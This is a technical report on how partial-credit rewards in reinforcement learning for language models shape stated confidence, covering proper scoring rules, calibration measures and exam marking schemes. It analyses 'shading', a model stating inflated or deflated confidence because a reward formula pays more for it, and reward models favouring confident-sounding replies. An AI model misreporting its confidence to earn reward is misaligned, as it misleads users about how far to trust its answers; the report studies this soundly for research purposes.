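# Partial credit rewards and distorted confidence reports in reinforcement learning for language models

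## Rewards, grades and stated confidence: the background

In language model training, partial credit is a reward between zero and full marks for an answer that is partly right or close to right. Suppose someone asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened, and the model replies, "It opened in 1867, I believe. I am 70% confident." The canal opened in 1869. If full marks are 1, a grader that accepts only the exact year gives this answer 0, while one that deducts 0.1 for each year of error gives it 0.8.

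The reply contains a year, a 70% confidence and the words "I believe", and a grader may score any part of it. It may compare the 70% with whether the answer was right. If the grader is a language model or a model of human preferences, its score may also depend on the wording, including the "I believe" and how sure or careful the whole reply sounds. Developers train models on all these kinds of scores, so the choice of what to score affects the confidence that users later read. In this report, an answer's score is the credit it receives on a scale from 0 to 1, and its stated confidence is the percentage or probability that the model writes next to it.

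### How a score changes a model

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce many different replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to a question, a grader scores each one, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine those probabilities) to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats, often on the same questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training that passes hundreds or thousands of times over the same few examples.

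In this process, the model has no correct answer to imitate and learns only from the score. In the simplest arrangement, one score covers the entire response, so the update shifts the probability of every word in the same direction. If the reply about the canal earns an above-average score for its year, "I am 70% confident" also becomes more likely, whether or not the grader assessed it.

Training methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trainers start with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its responses, and the trainers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any new response. They then train the first model to earn higher scores. These scores only approximate what users want, and heavy training exposes the places where the two differ. One of Lambert's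 examples is a verbose, confident-sounding response that scores well but is no more helpful than a plainer one.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns a reward of 1 if a program finds 77 in the answer field and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs unit tests, which compare what the model's program returns with known correct results.

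Many of the questions people ask a model have no answer key. For medical and scientific questions of this kind, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model draft a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted criteria per question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Another language model, the judge, checked each response against the rubric. In one version of the method, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met. RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has a single criterion. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample rubric on what to do when someone has chest pain. It gives two points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, two for mentioning a call to the emergency services, and one for naming the symptoms that make the case more urgent.

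Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an algorithm for turning scores into model updates, whether the scores come from a reward model, an automatic check or a rubric. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, sampled 64 responses to each question and used their average reward as the baseline. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, so if every response in a group gets the same score, the scores don't change the model. GRPO also rescales each response's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group.

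### Why trainers give partial credit, and in what forms

Such groups are common under right-or-wrong grading. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that on MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems, 83% of attempts earned zero and 74% of four-response groups gave no learning signal. If each attempt had failed independently with the same probability, only about 47% of groups (0.83 to the fourth power) would have consisted entirely of failures. The real figure is higher, presumably because failures cluster on the hard problems, where a trainer would most like the model to improve.

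In the extreme case, the starting model almost never produces the right output, so it may never receive a reward to learn from, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) points out. One remedy is to drop such tasks. Lambert reports that many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves in 20 to 80% of tries. Another is partial credit, which allows developers to keep the hard problems because two failed responses can receive different scores.

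Ahmadi and colleagues designed the reward for their medical rubrics to give partial credit, so a response that meets 17 of 18 criteria still earns some, where a pass-or-fail reward would treat it like one that meets none. Their best version reached 50.2% accuracy on heart-related questions, up from 36.2% for the base model. Because the base model had received none of their training, the gain does not show how much partial credit contributed. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) argue for partial credit on the grounds that a right-or-wrong check has only two levels, while a rubric with several criteria can rank a partial answer between a bad one and a nearly complete one. That ranking provides most of the information available early in training, when few responses are fully right.

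The credit comes in several forms:

- Share of tests or constraints passed. A program that passes seven of ten unit tests gets 0.7, where a stricter grader would give it 0.
- Progress towards a solution. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a judge gives credit for each of five valid components of the correct solution that a response contains. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) does something similar for long tasks, with credit for the points of a reference solution that the response reaches.
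- Rubric points, as in the chest-pain example.
- Closeness to the right number. The grader that gave 1867 a score of 0.8 is of this type, and its formula could as easily use percentage error or a cut-off beyond which the credit stops.
- Credit for abstention, that is, for declining to answer. An "I don't know" is neither partly right nor close to right, but a trainer may still give it, say, 0.3, so that it ranks above a wrong answer.

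The last item departs from ordinary practice. Damani, Puri and colleagues observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that the standard right-or-wrong reward penalizes abstention as much as an error. It also rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-grounded answer.

Partial credit can also slow learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how probability moves between outputs during training. In the simplest version of their model, the push on an output is its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a task has two constraints, each worth half a mark, and the model meets one constraint 40% of the time, both 1% of the time, and neither the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.21. The push on half-right outputs is 0.40 × (0.5 − 0.21), or 0.116, and the push on fully right ones is 0.01 × (1 − 0.21), or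 about 0.008. Training therefore at first strengthens half-right outputs roughly fifteen times as much as fully right ones.

With an all-or-nothing reward, the average reward is 0.01, and training reinforces only the fully right outputs. Shang and colleagues prove that the stall around mediocre outputs can last arbitrarily long. Their proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact updates, but in their experiments with language models, partial credit could also hurt when half-right outputs started out much more likely than right ones. So the case for partial credit is strongest when full success is too rare to learn from, and weaker when the model already succeeds occasionally and can easily settle on half-right outputs.

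### Calibration

The stated confidence needs a different standard from the answer, and it cannot be judged from a single reply. The canal answer is wrong, but that alone does not show that the confidence was wrong, because a model that is right seven times in ten when it writes 70% is also wrong three times in ten. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, about 20% of those at 20%, and about 95% of those at 95%. Damani and colleagues have the model write its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in separate tags so that a program can collect the numbers.

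The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), find each group's gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size.

Ten answers are far too few for a real measurement but enough to show the arithmetic. Say a model gives five answers at 90%, of which four are right, and five at 60%, of which two are right. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so

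ECE = (5/10) × |0.8 − 0.9| + (5/10) × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.

The model is overconfident at both levels. Suppose another model gives the same ten answers, six of them right, and states 60% confidence in each. All ten fall into one group whose average confidence equals its accuracy, so the ECE is zero, the best possible score. But a reader can't use these identical numbers to decide which answers to check. The overconfident model's numbers are more useful for this, because its answers at 90% are right twice as often as those at 60%.

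The two models differ in the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which Damani and colleagues report alongside ECE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model's AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. The model that always writes 60% gets 0.5, the value for confidence numbers that carry no information about which answers are right. A model can be well calibrated and still tend to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. If the first model had written 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%, its ECE would have been zero and its AUROC still 0.71.

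ECE measures calibration over a batch of answers, so a trainer who wants to base a reward on the confidence stated in each reply needs a rule that scores one stated confidence against one outcome. Such a rule is called a proper scoring rule if reporting the true probability earns the best score on average.

### What a reward favours

Researchers often say that a reward gives a model an incentive, for instance to guess. In this literature, a reward gives an incentive for whichever output has the highest expected score, which is the average credit the output would receive given the information available to the model. Damani and colleagues prove that a reward has a "calibration incentive", meaning that its expected value is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right. This is a property of the formula, so it would hold equally for a lookup table trained by the same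 procedure, and it doesn't imply that the model has any wish or plan.

Right-or-wrong grading is the simplest case. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an answer's expected score is its probability of being right. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0, so the reward favours guessing. The stated confidence doesn't affect the score, whether the model writes 5% or 99%. If models trained this way are overconfident, the cause must be something other than a reward for stating high confidence.

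Knowing that a reward favours a behaviour is also not enough to predict that training will produce it. Updates depend on the responses the model samples, and as the half-right outputs showed, they can strengthen responses other than the highest-reward one for a long time. Showing that a reward favours a behaviour therefore requires different evidence from showing that models trained on that reward exhibit it.

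Two distortions are possible with partial credit. The first is shading, where a model states a probability above or below the one it holds because doing so earns more reward. For example, it might state 85% when its knowledge supports 70%. The second is the hedged answer, which earns some credit in many cases and is given instead of the answer most likely to be right. A model whose knowledge points to either of two years might give a year midway between them, which is almost certainly wrong but never far off. The question is whether partial credit rewards either distortion, and if so, which forms of it do. Most of the published theory assumes that answers are simply right or wrong, so the argument about graded answers must rest partly on short derivations from that theory and partly on training experiments.

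## When a reward makes the honest probability the best report

Credit for closeness can distort a model's stated confidence even when its answer can only be right or wrong. Suppose a grader marks the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then separately scores the stated confidence, giving more credit the closer it is to that mark. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, given what the model knows, and let q be the confidence it states. The honest report is q = p, but whether that report earns the most credit depends on how the grader converts distance into credit.

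Under a proper scoring rule, no report scores higher on average than the honest one, and under a strictly proper rule, every other report scores lower. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and date the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

### Squared, logarithmic and plain distance

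The Brier score penalizes the squared distance. As a reward, it is −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, so its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right-hand side contains q, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when q = p. The second term is the penalty for not knowing the outcome, which no report can reduce.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the report assigned to the actual outcome, which is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which changes with q at the rate p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). This rate is positive below q = p, zero at q = p and negative above it, so the honest report is again the best. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score as a training reward for a language model and gave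 this derivation as proof that the behaviour with the highest expected reward is perfectly calibrated.

A third rule looks just as reasonable: one minus the plain distance between confidence and outcome. It pays q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one, which comes to

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

on average. If p is 0.7, the expected value is 0.3 + 0.4q, so every extra point of confidence earns more and stating 100% pays best. If p is below 0.5, the coefficient of q is negative and 0% pays best. Only at exactly 50% does the honest report do as well as any other, and there all reports earn the same.

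The table gives expected scores when p is 0.7. Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because the rules use different scales.

| Rule | State 50% | State 70% | State 90% | State 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (squared distance) | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Log | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.76 | minus infinity |
| One minus plain distance | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

This is the simplest case of distance-based credit producing shading, and squaring the distance fixes it. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model raises its reported confidence from 70% to 71%. Under plain distance, the change gains 0.01 if the answer is right and loses 0.01 if it is wrong. The answer is more likely to be right, so the change raises the expected reward. Under the Brier score, which squares the distance, the change gains only about 0.006 if the answer is right and loses about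 0.014 if it is wrong. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, the gain and the loss almost cancel.

The same balance gives a quick test for any proposed reward. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use a condition equivalent to

q f′(q) + (1 − q) g′(q) = 0 at every q,

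where the primes denote slopes, and f must not fall, nor g rise, as q increases. The Brier and log scores pass. For plain distance the left-hand side is 2q − 1, which is zero only at 50%.

Gneiting and Raftery discuss a version of the plain-distance rule, the linear score, which they call improper "despite its intuitive appeal". In 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind for training language models, the negative absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not proper either. Smoothing may reduce the problem, though. If the measure averages correctness over many attempts at a question, it lies close to p, so a report close to p keeps the difference small.

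Proper scoring rules all make p the best report, but they penalize errors differently. When p is 0.7, the Brier score lowers the expected reward by 0.04 for a report of either 50% or 90%. The log score lowers it by about 0.08 for 50% and 0.15 for 90%, so it penalizes this overstatement almost twice as heavily as the equal understatement. This difference matters only if the model's reports contain errors.

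### The general form

All proper rules for a right-or-wrong outcome share one construction, apart from some technical exceptions involving infinite scores. McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971) developed it, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version. Start with a convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that bends upwards or runs straight but never bends downwards. For a report q, draw the tangent line that touches the curve at q. If the answer is right, pay the height of that line at 1, and if it is wrong, pay its height at 0:

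- right: G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)
- wrong: G(q) − qG′(q)

The expected score is then the height of the same line at p, which is G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the honest report's tangent, which touches the curve at p, is at least as high there as any other. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other tangent is strictly lower at p, and the rule is strictly proper. G(p) = p² − p gives the Brier score, and G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the log score.

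The plain-distance rule also assigns a line to each report, running from 1 − q on the left to q on the right, but all these lines cross at the halfway point. To the right of that point, the line that rises most steeply is the highest, and it belongs to the report of 100%.

Schervish (1989) instead built proper rules out of yes-or-no decisions. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a bet that wins 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong. The bet earns p − t on average, so it is worth taking only if p exceeds t. A stated confidence of q commits the model to every bet with a threshold below q, so an honest report includes all the favourable bets and no others. If p is 0.7, a report of 85% also includes the bets between 0.70 and 0.85, each of which loses on average. Adding up the payoffs with equal weight on every threshold gives half the Brier score plus a term that doesn't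 depend on q. The log score comes from putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where users decide whether to trust an answer almost completely or hardly at all.

### Rescaling, rounding, capping and ranking

Trainers usually modify a textbook rule by shifting it to a convenient range, combining it with other scores or limiting its extremes. Some of these changes keep the honest probability the best report. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant does, and so does adding a term that depends on the outcome but not on the report, as *The geometry of proper scoring rules* shows. A trainer who wants positive rewards can therefore use 1 − (outcome − q)², and Bani-Harouni and colleagues could rescale the log score to run from −1 to 1. A weighted average of proper rules is also proper. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses such an average, scoring each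 of several points of a text with a proper rule. These results assume that the report cannot change the outcome. When the same reward also trains the answer, the added outcome term matters as well ("Rewards that score the answer and the confidence together").

Rounding does little harm when the model can only choose from a fixed list of values. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had the model state a whole number from 0 to 10, and under the Brier score the best choice from such a list is the value nearest to p. Rounding can reward a dishonest report when the grader sorts free reports into bands that don't fit the scoring rule. Suppose the grader treats everything below 50% as 25%, everything from 50% to 90% as 70%, and everything above 90% as 95%, then applies the Brier score. If p is 85%, it is closer to 95% than to 70%, so the model gets a better expected score by stating 91% than by stating 85%.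 Moving the upper boundary to 82.5%, halfway between 70% and 95%, would remove this incentive.

Rounding the score itself is worse. If the grader gives full credit when the squared distance is below 0.1 and none otherwise, an honest report of 60% never earns credit, but a report of 70% earns full credit whenever the answer is right.

The log score has no lower limit, so a single confident error can produce an enormous penalty, but capping the penalty requires similar care. Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip the confidence at 0.001 and 0.999 before taking the logarithm. The model then can't learn to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%, a loss they reasonably regard as minor. A tight cap on the penalty, however, can make exaggeration the better strategy. If no penalty can exceed 1 and p is 0.7, an honest report earns −0.55 on average, while a report of 100% earns −0.30, because a fully confident error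 is penalized no more than a moderately confident one. The capped rule therefore rewards all-or-nothing reports, as plain distance does.

Rewarding models by rank can encourage dishonest reports even if the underlying score is unchanged. Suppose two models give the same answer, which has a 0.7 probability of being right, and only the model with the better Brier score earns a point, with ties split. If both state 70%, each can expect half a point. If one states 71% instead, it wins whenever the answer is right, so it can expect 0.7 points. The incentive to exaggerate comes from rewarding first place, and researchers can still safely compare honest forecasts by their average scores. Skill scores, used in weather forecasting, have a related problem. They express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that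 skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier skill score the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

### A side payment for sounding sure

A proper scoring rule can also be part of a larger reward that depends on the stated confidence in some other way. In RLHF, for example, the reward model may give higher scores to responses that sound sure. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Leng and colleagues that standard reward models are biased towards high stated confidence.

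In the simplest case, the grader adds b times q to a Brier reward, whatever the outcome. The expected reward becomes

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + bq.

The slope of the expected reward is −2(q − p) + b, so the expected reward is highest at q = p + b/2. A bonus of b = 0.2 for confidence therefore moves the best report from 70% to 80%, and a bonus of the same size for caution (b = −0.2) moves it to 60%. The shift also depends on the weight the trainer gives the Brier term. Halving that weight doubles the shift, so with b = 0.2 the best report for a model at 70% becomes 90%.

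Within most of the range, this shift is the same for every p, so a user who knew b could subtract it. Near the top, the user can no longer recover p. With b = 0.2, for example, every p from 0.9 upwards leads to a report of 100%. The log score, on its ordinary scale, is distorted somewhat less. Its best report satisfies q − p = bq(1 − q), so the same bonus moves 70% to about 74%, and the shift shrinks towards zero at both ends. With plain distance, the best report at p = 0.7 is already 100%, so a bonus for confidence changes nothing, but a bonus for caution larger than 0.4 moves it straight to 0%.

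The extra reward earned by shading is small compared with the distortion. Under the Brier score, moving from p to p + b/2 gains b²/4, which is only 0.01 when b is 0.2. Lu and colleagues call a rule ε-approximately proper if no misreport can gain more than ε over the honest report. With b at 0.2, this reward is 0.01-approximately proper, but the report that maximizes it is off by ten percentage points. A trainer who checks only how much a model could gain by misreporting may therefore underestimate the effect on calibration. However, such a small gain could be hard for training to pick up from noisy rewards.

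### Exam marks as a second test

Psychologists and mathematicians worked on this problem in student testing long before language models. Massengill and Shuford (1966) recount in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* that several researchers in Japan, Europe and the United States independently devised ways of scoring a student's probabilities in the early 1960s. One of them was the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose 1965 claim is quoted in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (Leclercq and Poumay, 2004): "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible". A student who can rule out two of four options knows more than one who can rule out none, but a single ticked box doesn't show that difference in knowledge.

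Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) unified this work in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*. They looked for scoring systems under which students maximize their expected score if and only if they report their true probabilities. They derived the necessary and sufficient condition for a system to have this property when a question has two possible answers, and gave a method for generating a practically unlimited number of such systems. They also covered questions where the student has to supply the answer, as a language model usually does.

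Most exams that ask for confidence offer a few levels instead of a percentage. Confidence-based marking, which Gardner-Medwin described in 2006, has three levels. The expected mark at each level can be calculated from the marks for right and wrong answers.

| Level | Right | Wrong | Expected mark | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | +1 | 0 | p | below 2/3 |
| 2 (middle) | +2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | between 2/3 and 0.8 |
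| 3 (high) | +3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | above 0.8 |

A student who is 70% sure expects 0.7 marks at the low level, 0.8 at the middle and 0.3 at the high one. Each level's expected mark is a straight line in p, and the highest of the three at each point forms a convex curve with corners at 2/3 and 0.8. Confidence-based marking is thus a proper rule in bands, with boundaries that are sensitive to the marks assigned. If a wrong answer at the top level lost 4 marks instead of 6, the top level would overtake the low one at 2/3, and the middle level would never be the best choice.

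Elimination scoring, which goes back to Coombs, Milholland and Womer in 1956, gives students credit for partial knowledge without requiring them to state probabilities. Students cross out the options they believe are wrong. In one version, the score is the share of wrong options crossed out, or zero if they cross out the right one. Suppose a student gives four options probabilities of 50, 40, 6 and 4%. Crossing out all but the favourite has an expected score of 0.5. Crossing out only the last two scores two thirds with probability 0.9, or 0.6 on average, so the student does better by keeping the two most likely options. If the probabilities were 70, 20, 7 and 3%, keeping only the favourite would score 0.7 on average and keeping two options only 0.6. The response therefore carries some information about the student's uncertainty, but only a few bits. Massengill and Shuford compared six scoring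 systems and concluded that only direct reports of probability, scored properly, could satisfactorily separate guessing from knowledge.

Properness also assumes that people understand the rule and care only about their average score, which isn't always true of students. Leclercq and Poumay used marking schemes with 12 values for years and found that these encouraged some students to state 60% every time, because it seemed to give the best score for the least risk. They switched to simple bonuses. Students get one point if their average confidence on right answers is above 50%, and another if their average on wrong answers is below 50%. Those who earn both get a third point if the gap between the two averages is more than 20 points.

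These bonuses are easy to explain, but the third can reward exaggeration. A perfectly calibrated student who gives 30 answers at 60% confidence and 20 at 20% will get 22 right and 28 wrong. Average confidence will be about 53% on the right answers and 37% on the wrong ones, and this 16-point gap is too small to earn the third bonus. If the student instead rounds every 60% up to 100% and every 20% down to 0%, the averages become 82% and 43%, and the student earns all three bonuses. As with plain distance, this happens because each average rises and falls in proportion to the stated confidence.

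*Check The Scoreboard* (August 2026) applied exam schemes of this kind to 31 language models released by the end of 2025, using multiple-choice questions from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). The researchers described each scheme in the prompt and scored the replies accordingly, without training the models. The results therefore show how models respond to a stated rule, but not what reinforcement learning under that rule would do.

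Confidence-based marking hardly changed the models' ranking. On ARC, its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by plain accuracy, while rewording the ordinary prompt alone gave 0.93. Elimination scoring changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.80. Most models chose the high confidence level for most questions on ARC and MMLU and moved towards the lower levels on the harder SuperGPQA, which the marking scheme rewards. The high confidence on ARC does not by itself show overconfidence, because every model answered at least 80% of those questions correctly under ordinary marking. At that accuracy, the top level would have scored at least as well as the others even for a model that could not tell which of its answers were wrong.

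Other responses clearly lost the models points. Another scheme, negative marking, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer among n options. A blind guess then earns zero on average, and Massengill and Shuford had worked out for the same formula that answering raises the expected score whenever one option seems likelier than the rest. Yet Cohere's Command R+ abstained more than any other model. It scored 0.618 on MMLU, but would have earned about 0.67 by answering every question at its ordinary accuracy of 75.1%. Llama 3.1 models similarly tended not to cross out options.

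Some of the prompts complicate the comparison. One scheme asked models to divide a weight of 1 among the options and used the Brier score, but the prompt didn't give the formula. It stated that more weight on the correct answer would earn a higher score, which is also true of plain distance, where the best report puts all the weight on the most likely option. In the elimination scheme with penalties, the published marks make it worth crossing out any option with a probability below 1/n (25% for four options), but the marks in the prompt make it worthwhile only below 1/(n + 1) (20%). Formatting probably interfered too, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.002 on MMLU when dividing weights, although it answered 75% of the same questions correctly under ordinary marking.

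*Check The Scoreboard* also tested whether a model's responses agreed across schemes. A model should not cross out the option it picks as its answer, and it should give that option at least as much weight as any other. Breaking these conditions never improves the expected score under either scheme, so violations are errors rather than shading. Smaller models and those without extended reasoning tended to break them more often. For such models, a proper rule has no single p to reward, because the probability implied by their responses changes with how the question is asked.

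## What a confidence number means when answers are graded by degrees

Under a proper scoring rule for right-or-wrong answers, the best confidence to report is the probability of being right. If the grader can also award 0.5 or 0.8, "being right" is no longer a single event. Damani and colleagues define scoring rules and prove their results only for outcomes of 0 or 1. A trainer can still put a graded score into the same formulas, and a short derivation shows which confidence report they then reward.

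### The best report is the expected score

Let s be the score an answer receives and m its expected score, given what the model knows. If the penalty for stating a confidence of q is (q − s)², the average penalty is

E[(q − s)²] = (q − m)² + Var(s),

where Var(s), the variance, is the average squared distance between the score and m. The report affects only the first term, so the penalty is lowest at q = m. Under right-or-wrong grading m equals p and the variance equals p(1 − p), which gives back the formula for the Brier score.

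Cross-entropy, which extends the log score to graded labels, is also minimized on average when the stated confidence q equals the expected score m. For an answer with score s, the penalty is −s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q). This is linear in s, so averaging replaces s with m and gives the expected log penalty for an event of probability m. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the best stated confidence as the expected validity of the answer, which applies to both right-or-wrong grading and partial credit.

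These are two cases of an older result in forecasting. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), a scoring function makes the mean the best forecast if and only if it is a Bregman function, which measures the gap at s between a convex curve and its tangent at q. This is the same tangent construction as for proper rules, except that s can now also take values between 0 and 1.

*Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) notes that absolute distance rewards reporting a different number, the median. The median is the score with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. When scores can only be 0 or 1 and the probability p of a 1 is 0.7, the median is 1, so the expected reward under absolute distance is highest for stating 100%.

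Small changes to a distance formula can also change which prediction earns the highest expected reward. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained models to predict the scores from 0 to 9 that a judge would give their responses on five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Their reward divides the average absolute error by 9, subtracts it from 1 and squares the result. They added the square to put more pressure on large disagreements, but it does the opposite, because the first point of average error lowers the reward by 0.21 and the fifth lowers it by only 0.11. If the judge gave 9 on every attribute with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the best prediction would be 9, although the expected score is 6.3. This gap between the best prediction and the expected score matters less when the response largely determines the judge's scores.

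### Expected score and the chance of being right

Suppose the question is who led the company that built the Suez Canal and in what year the canal opened, with half a mark for each part. The model's knowledge settles the name, Ferdinand de Lesseps, but gives its year only a 30% chance of being right. The answer is then fully right with probability 0.3 and half right otherwise, so

m = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

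The squared penalty averages 0.0525 when the model states 65% confidence and 0.175 when it states 30%, so training favours stating 65%. A user who reads this as the chance that the answer is fully correct will expect 65 of 100 such answers to be fully correct, but only 30 will be. The model's calibration error is zero when measured against the scores and 35 percentage points when measured against full correctness.

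Partial credit raises the expected score m above the chance of full marks by exactly the credit expected from imperfect answers, which here is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. Someone who knows only that m is 0.65 can't work out the chance of full marks, which could be anything from 0 to 65%.

The expected score also depends on the marking scheme. If a half-right answer earned 0.25, the best confidence report would fall to 47.5%, even though the chance of being fully right stayed at 30%. A half mark can also cover different faults. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instructs its judge to give a criterion 0.5 when the response is partially correct, incomplete or has minor errors.

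The table adds two answers that share an expected score of 0.5.

| Possible scores | Expected score | Median score | Chance of full marks | Chance of at least half marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks 30%, half marks 70% | 0.65 | 0.5 | 30% | 100% |
| Half marks for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Coin flip between full marks and zero | 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 | 50% | 50% |

A model that reports expected scores writes 50% both for an answer it is certain will earn half marks and for one it considers equally likely to earn full marks or none. A user would want to fill in what the first answer is missing, but check whether the second is right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that one number can express either x% confidence that an answer is fully correct or full confidence that it is x% correct.

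Philosophers face this problem when they study vague statements, such as calling a man bald when he has some hair left. Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, discusses Nicholas Smith's proposal that a degree of belief is an expected truth value. On that account, someone who is certain that a statement is half true has the same degree of belief, 0.5, as someone who thinks it equally likely to be wholly true or wholly false. One number can therefore coherently summarize both kinds of doubt, but a reader can't tell from it how much of each is present.

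### Shading, a changed meaning and plain error

If a model states 65% confidence in an answer that has a 30% chance of being fully right, its confidence looks inflated. Whether it is depends on what earns reward and what the model's knowledge supports.

With a squared penalty on the graded score, the confidence number becomes an honest expected score. Relabelling it "expected share of the marks" would make it accurate without any retraining. But if the prompt explicitly asks for the chance that the whole answer is right, the correct report is 30%, while the expected reward is highest at 65%. A user who trusts the prompt's wording is then no better off than with a distorted probability.

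Shading occurs when the report that earns the highest reward differs from the quantity the reward is supposed to elicit. If the trainer adds a bonus of 0.2 times q to the squared-distance reward, the best report for the canal answer rises from 65% to 75%. That is neither the answer's expected score nor its chance of reaching any particular mark, so relabeling the number would not make it accurate. A plain-distance reward is a less clear case because it moves the best report to 50%, which is too low for an expected score but correct as a median.

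A model can misreport its confidence even when the reward is sound. Suppose it assigns 60% probability to the year it gives, but such years are right only 30% of the time. Its expected score is then 0.8, so it reports 80%. The squared penalty averages 0.075 for this report and 0.0525 for a report of 65%, the true average score, so further training should correct the mistake. Further training with the confidence bonus would instead hold the report at 75%.

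To tell these cases apart, a researcher can group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its average score, as in the ECE. If answers marked 65% average 0.65, the number is a sound expected score, whatever its label. If they average something else, the researcher can check whether the formula gives a higher reward for the gap. Even if it does, part of the gap could be error, and only retraining without the suspected term would separate that error from the reward's effect.

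### Existing work with graded labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, avoid the mismatch by asking models to predict the same quantity that is scored. Most of their work concerns right-or-wrong answers, but an extension covers two tasks with partial credit. In IF-multi, models follow instructions containing three to five checkable constraints, and in APPS, they write programs that must pass a set of tests. The researchers asked Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters what fraction of the constraints or tests the models expected to satisfy. They then computed the Brier score and ECE as usual, with the actual fraction in place of the 0 or 1.

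The larger model scored higher on both tasks (55.1% against 44.1% on IF-multi, 53.2% against 31.7% on APPS). It also looked better calibrated, by 5.8 to 8.0 points depending on the task and measure. Yang and colleagues suspected that higher scores alone could produce this calibration advantage. They compared the models again, first only on problems where both had earned the same score, then after reweighting the larger model's results to match the smaller one's distribution of scores. After both adjustments, the larger model looked worse calibrated, by 1.4 to 9.8 points.

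This reversal doesn't show that the larger model's reports are further from its own expected scores. Suppose it had reported 53.2%, its actual average score, for every APPS program. Reweighting its results down to an average of about 31.7% would then give it a calibration error of more than 20 points. Selecting or reweighting answers by the scores they earned penalizes a stronger model for correctly predicting higher scores.

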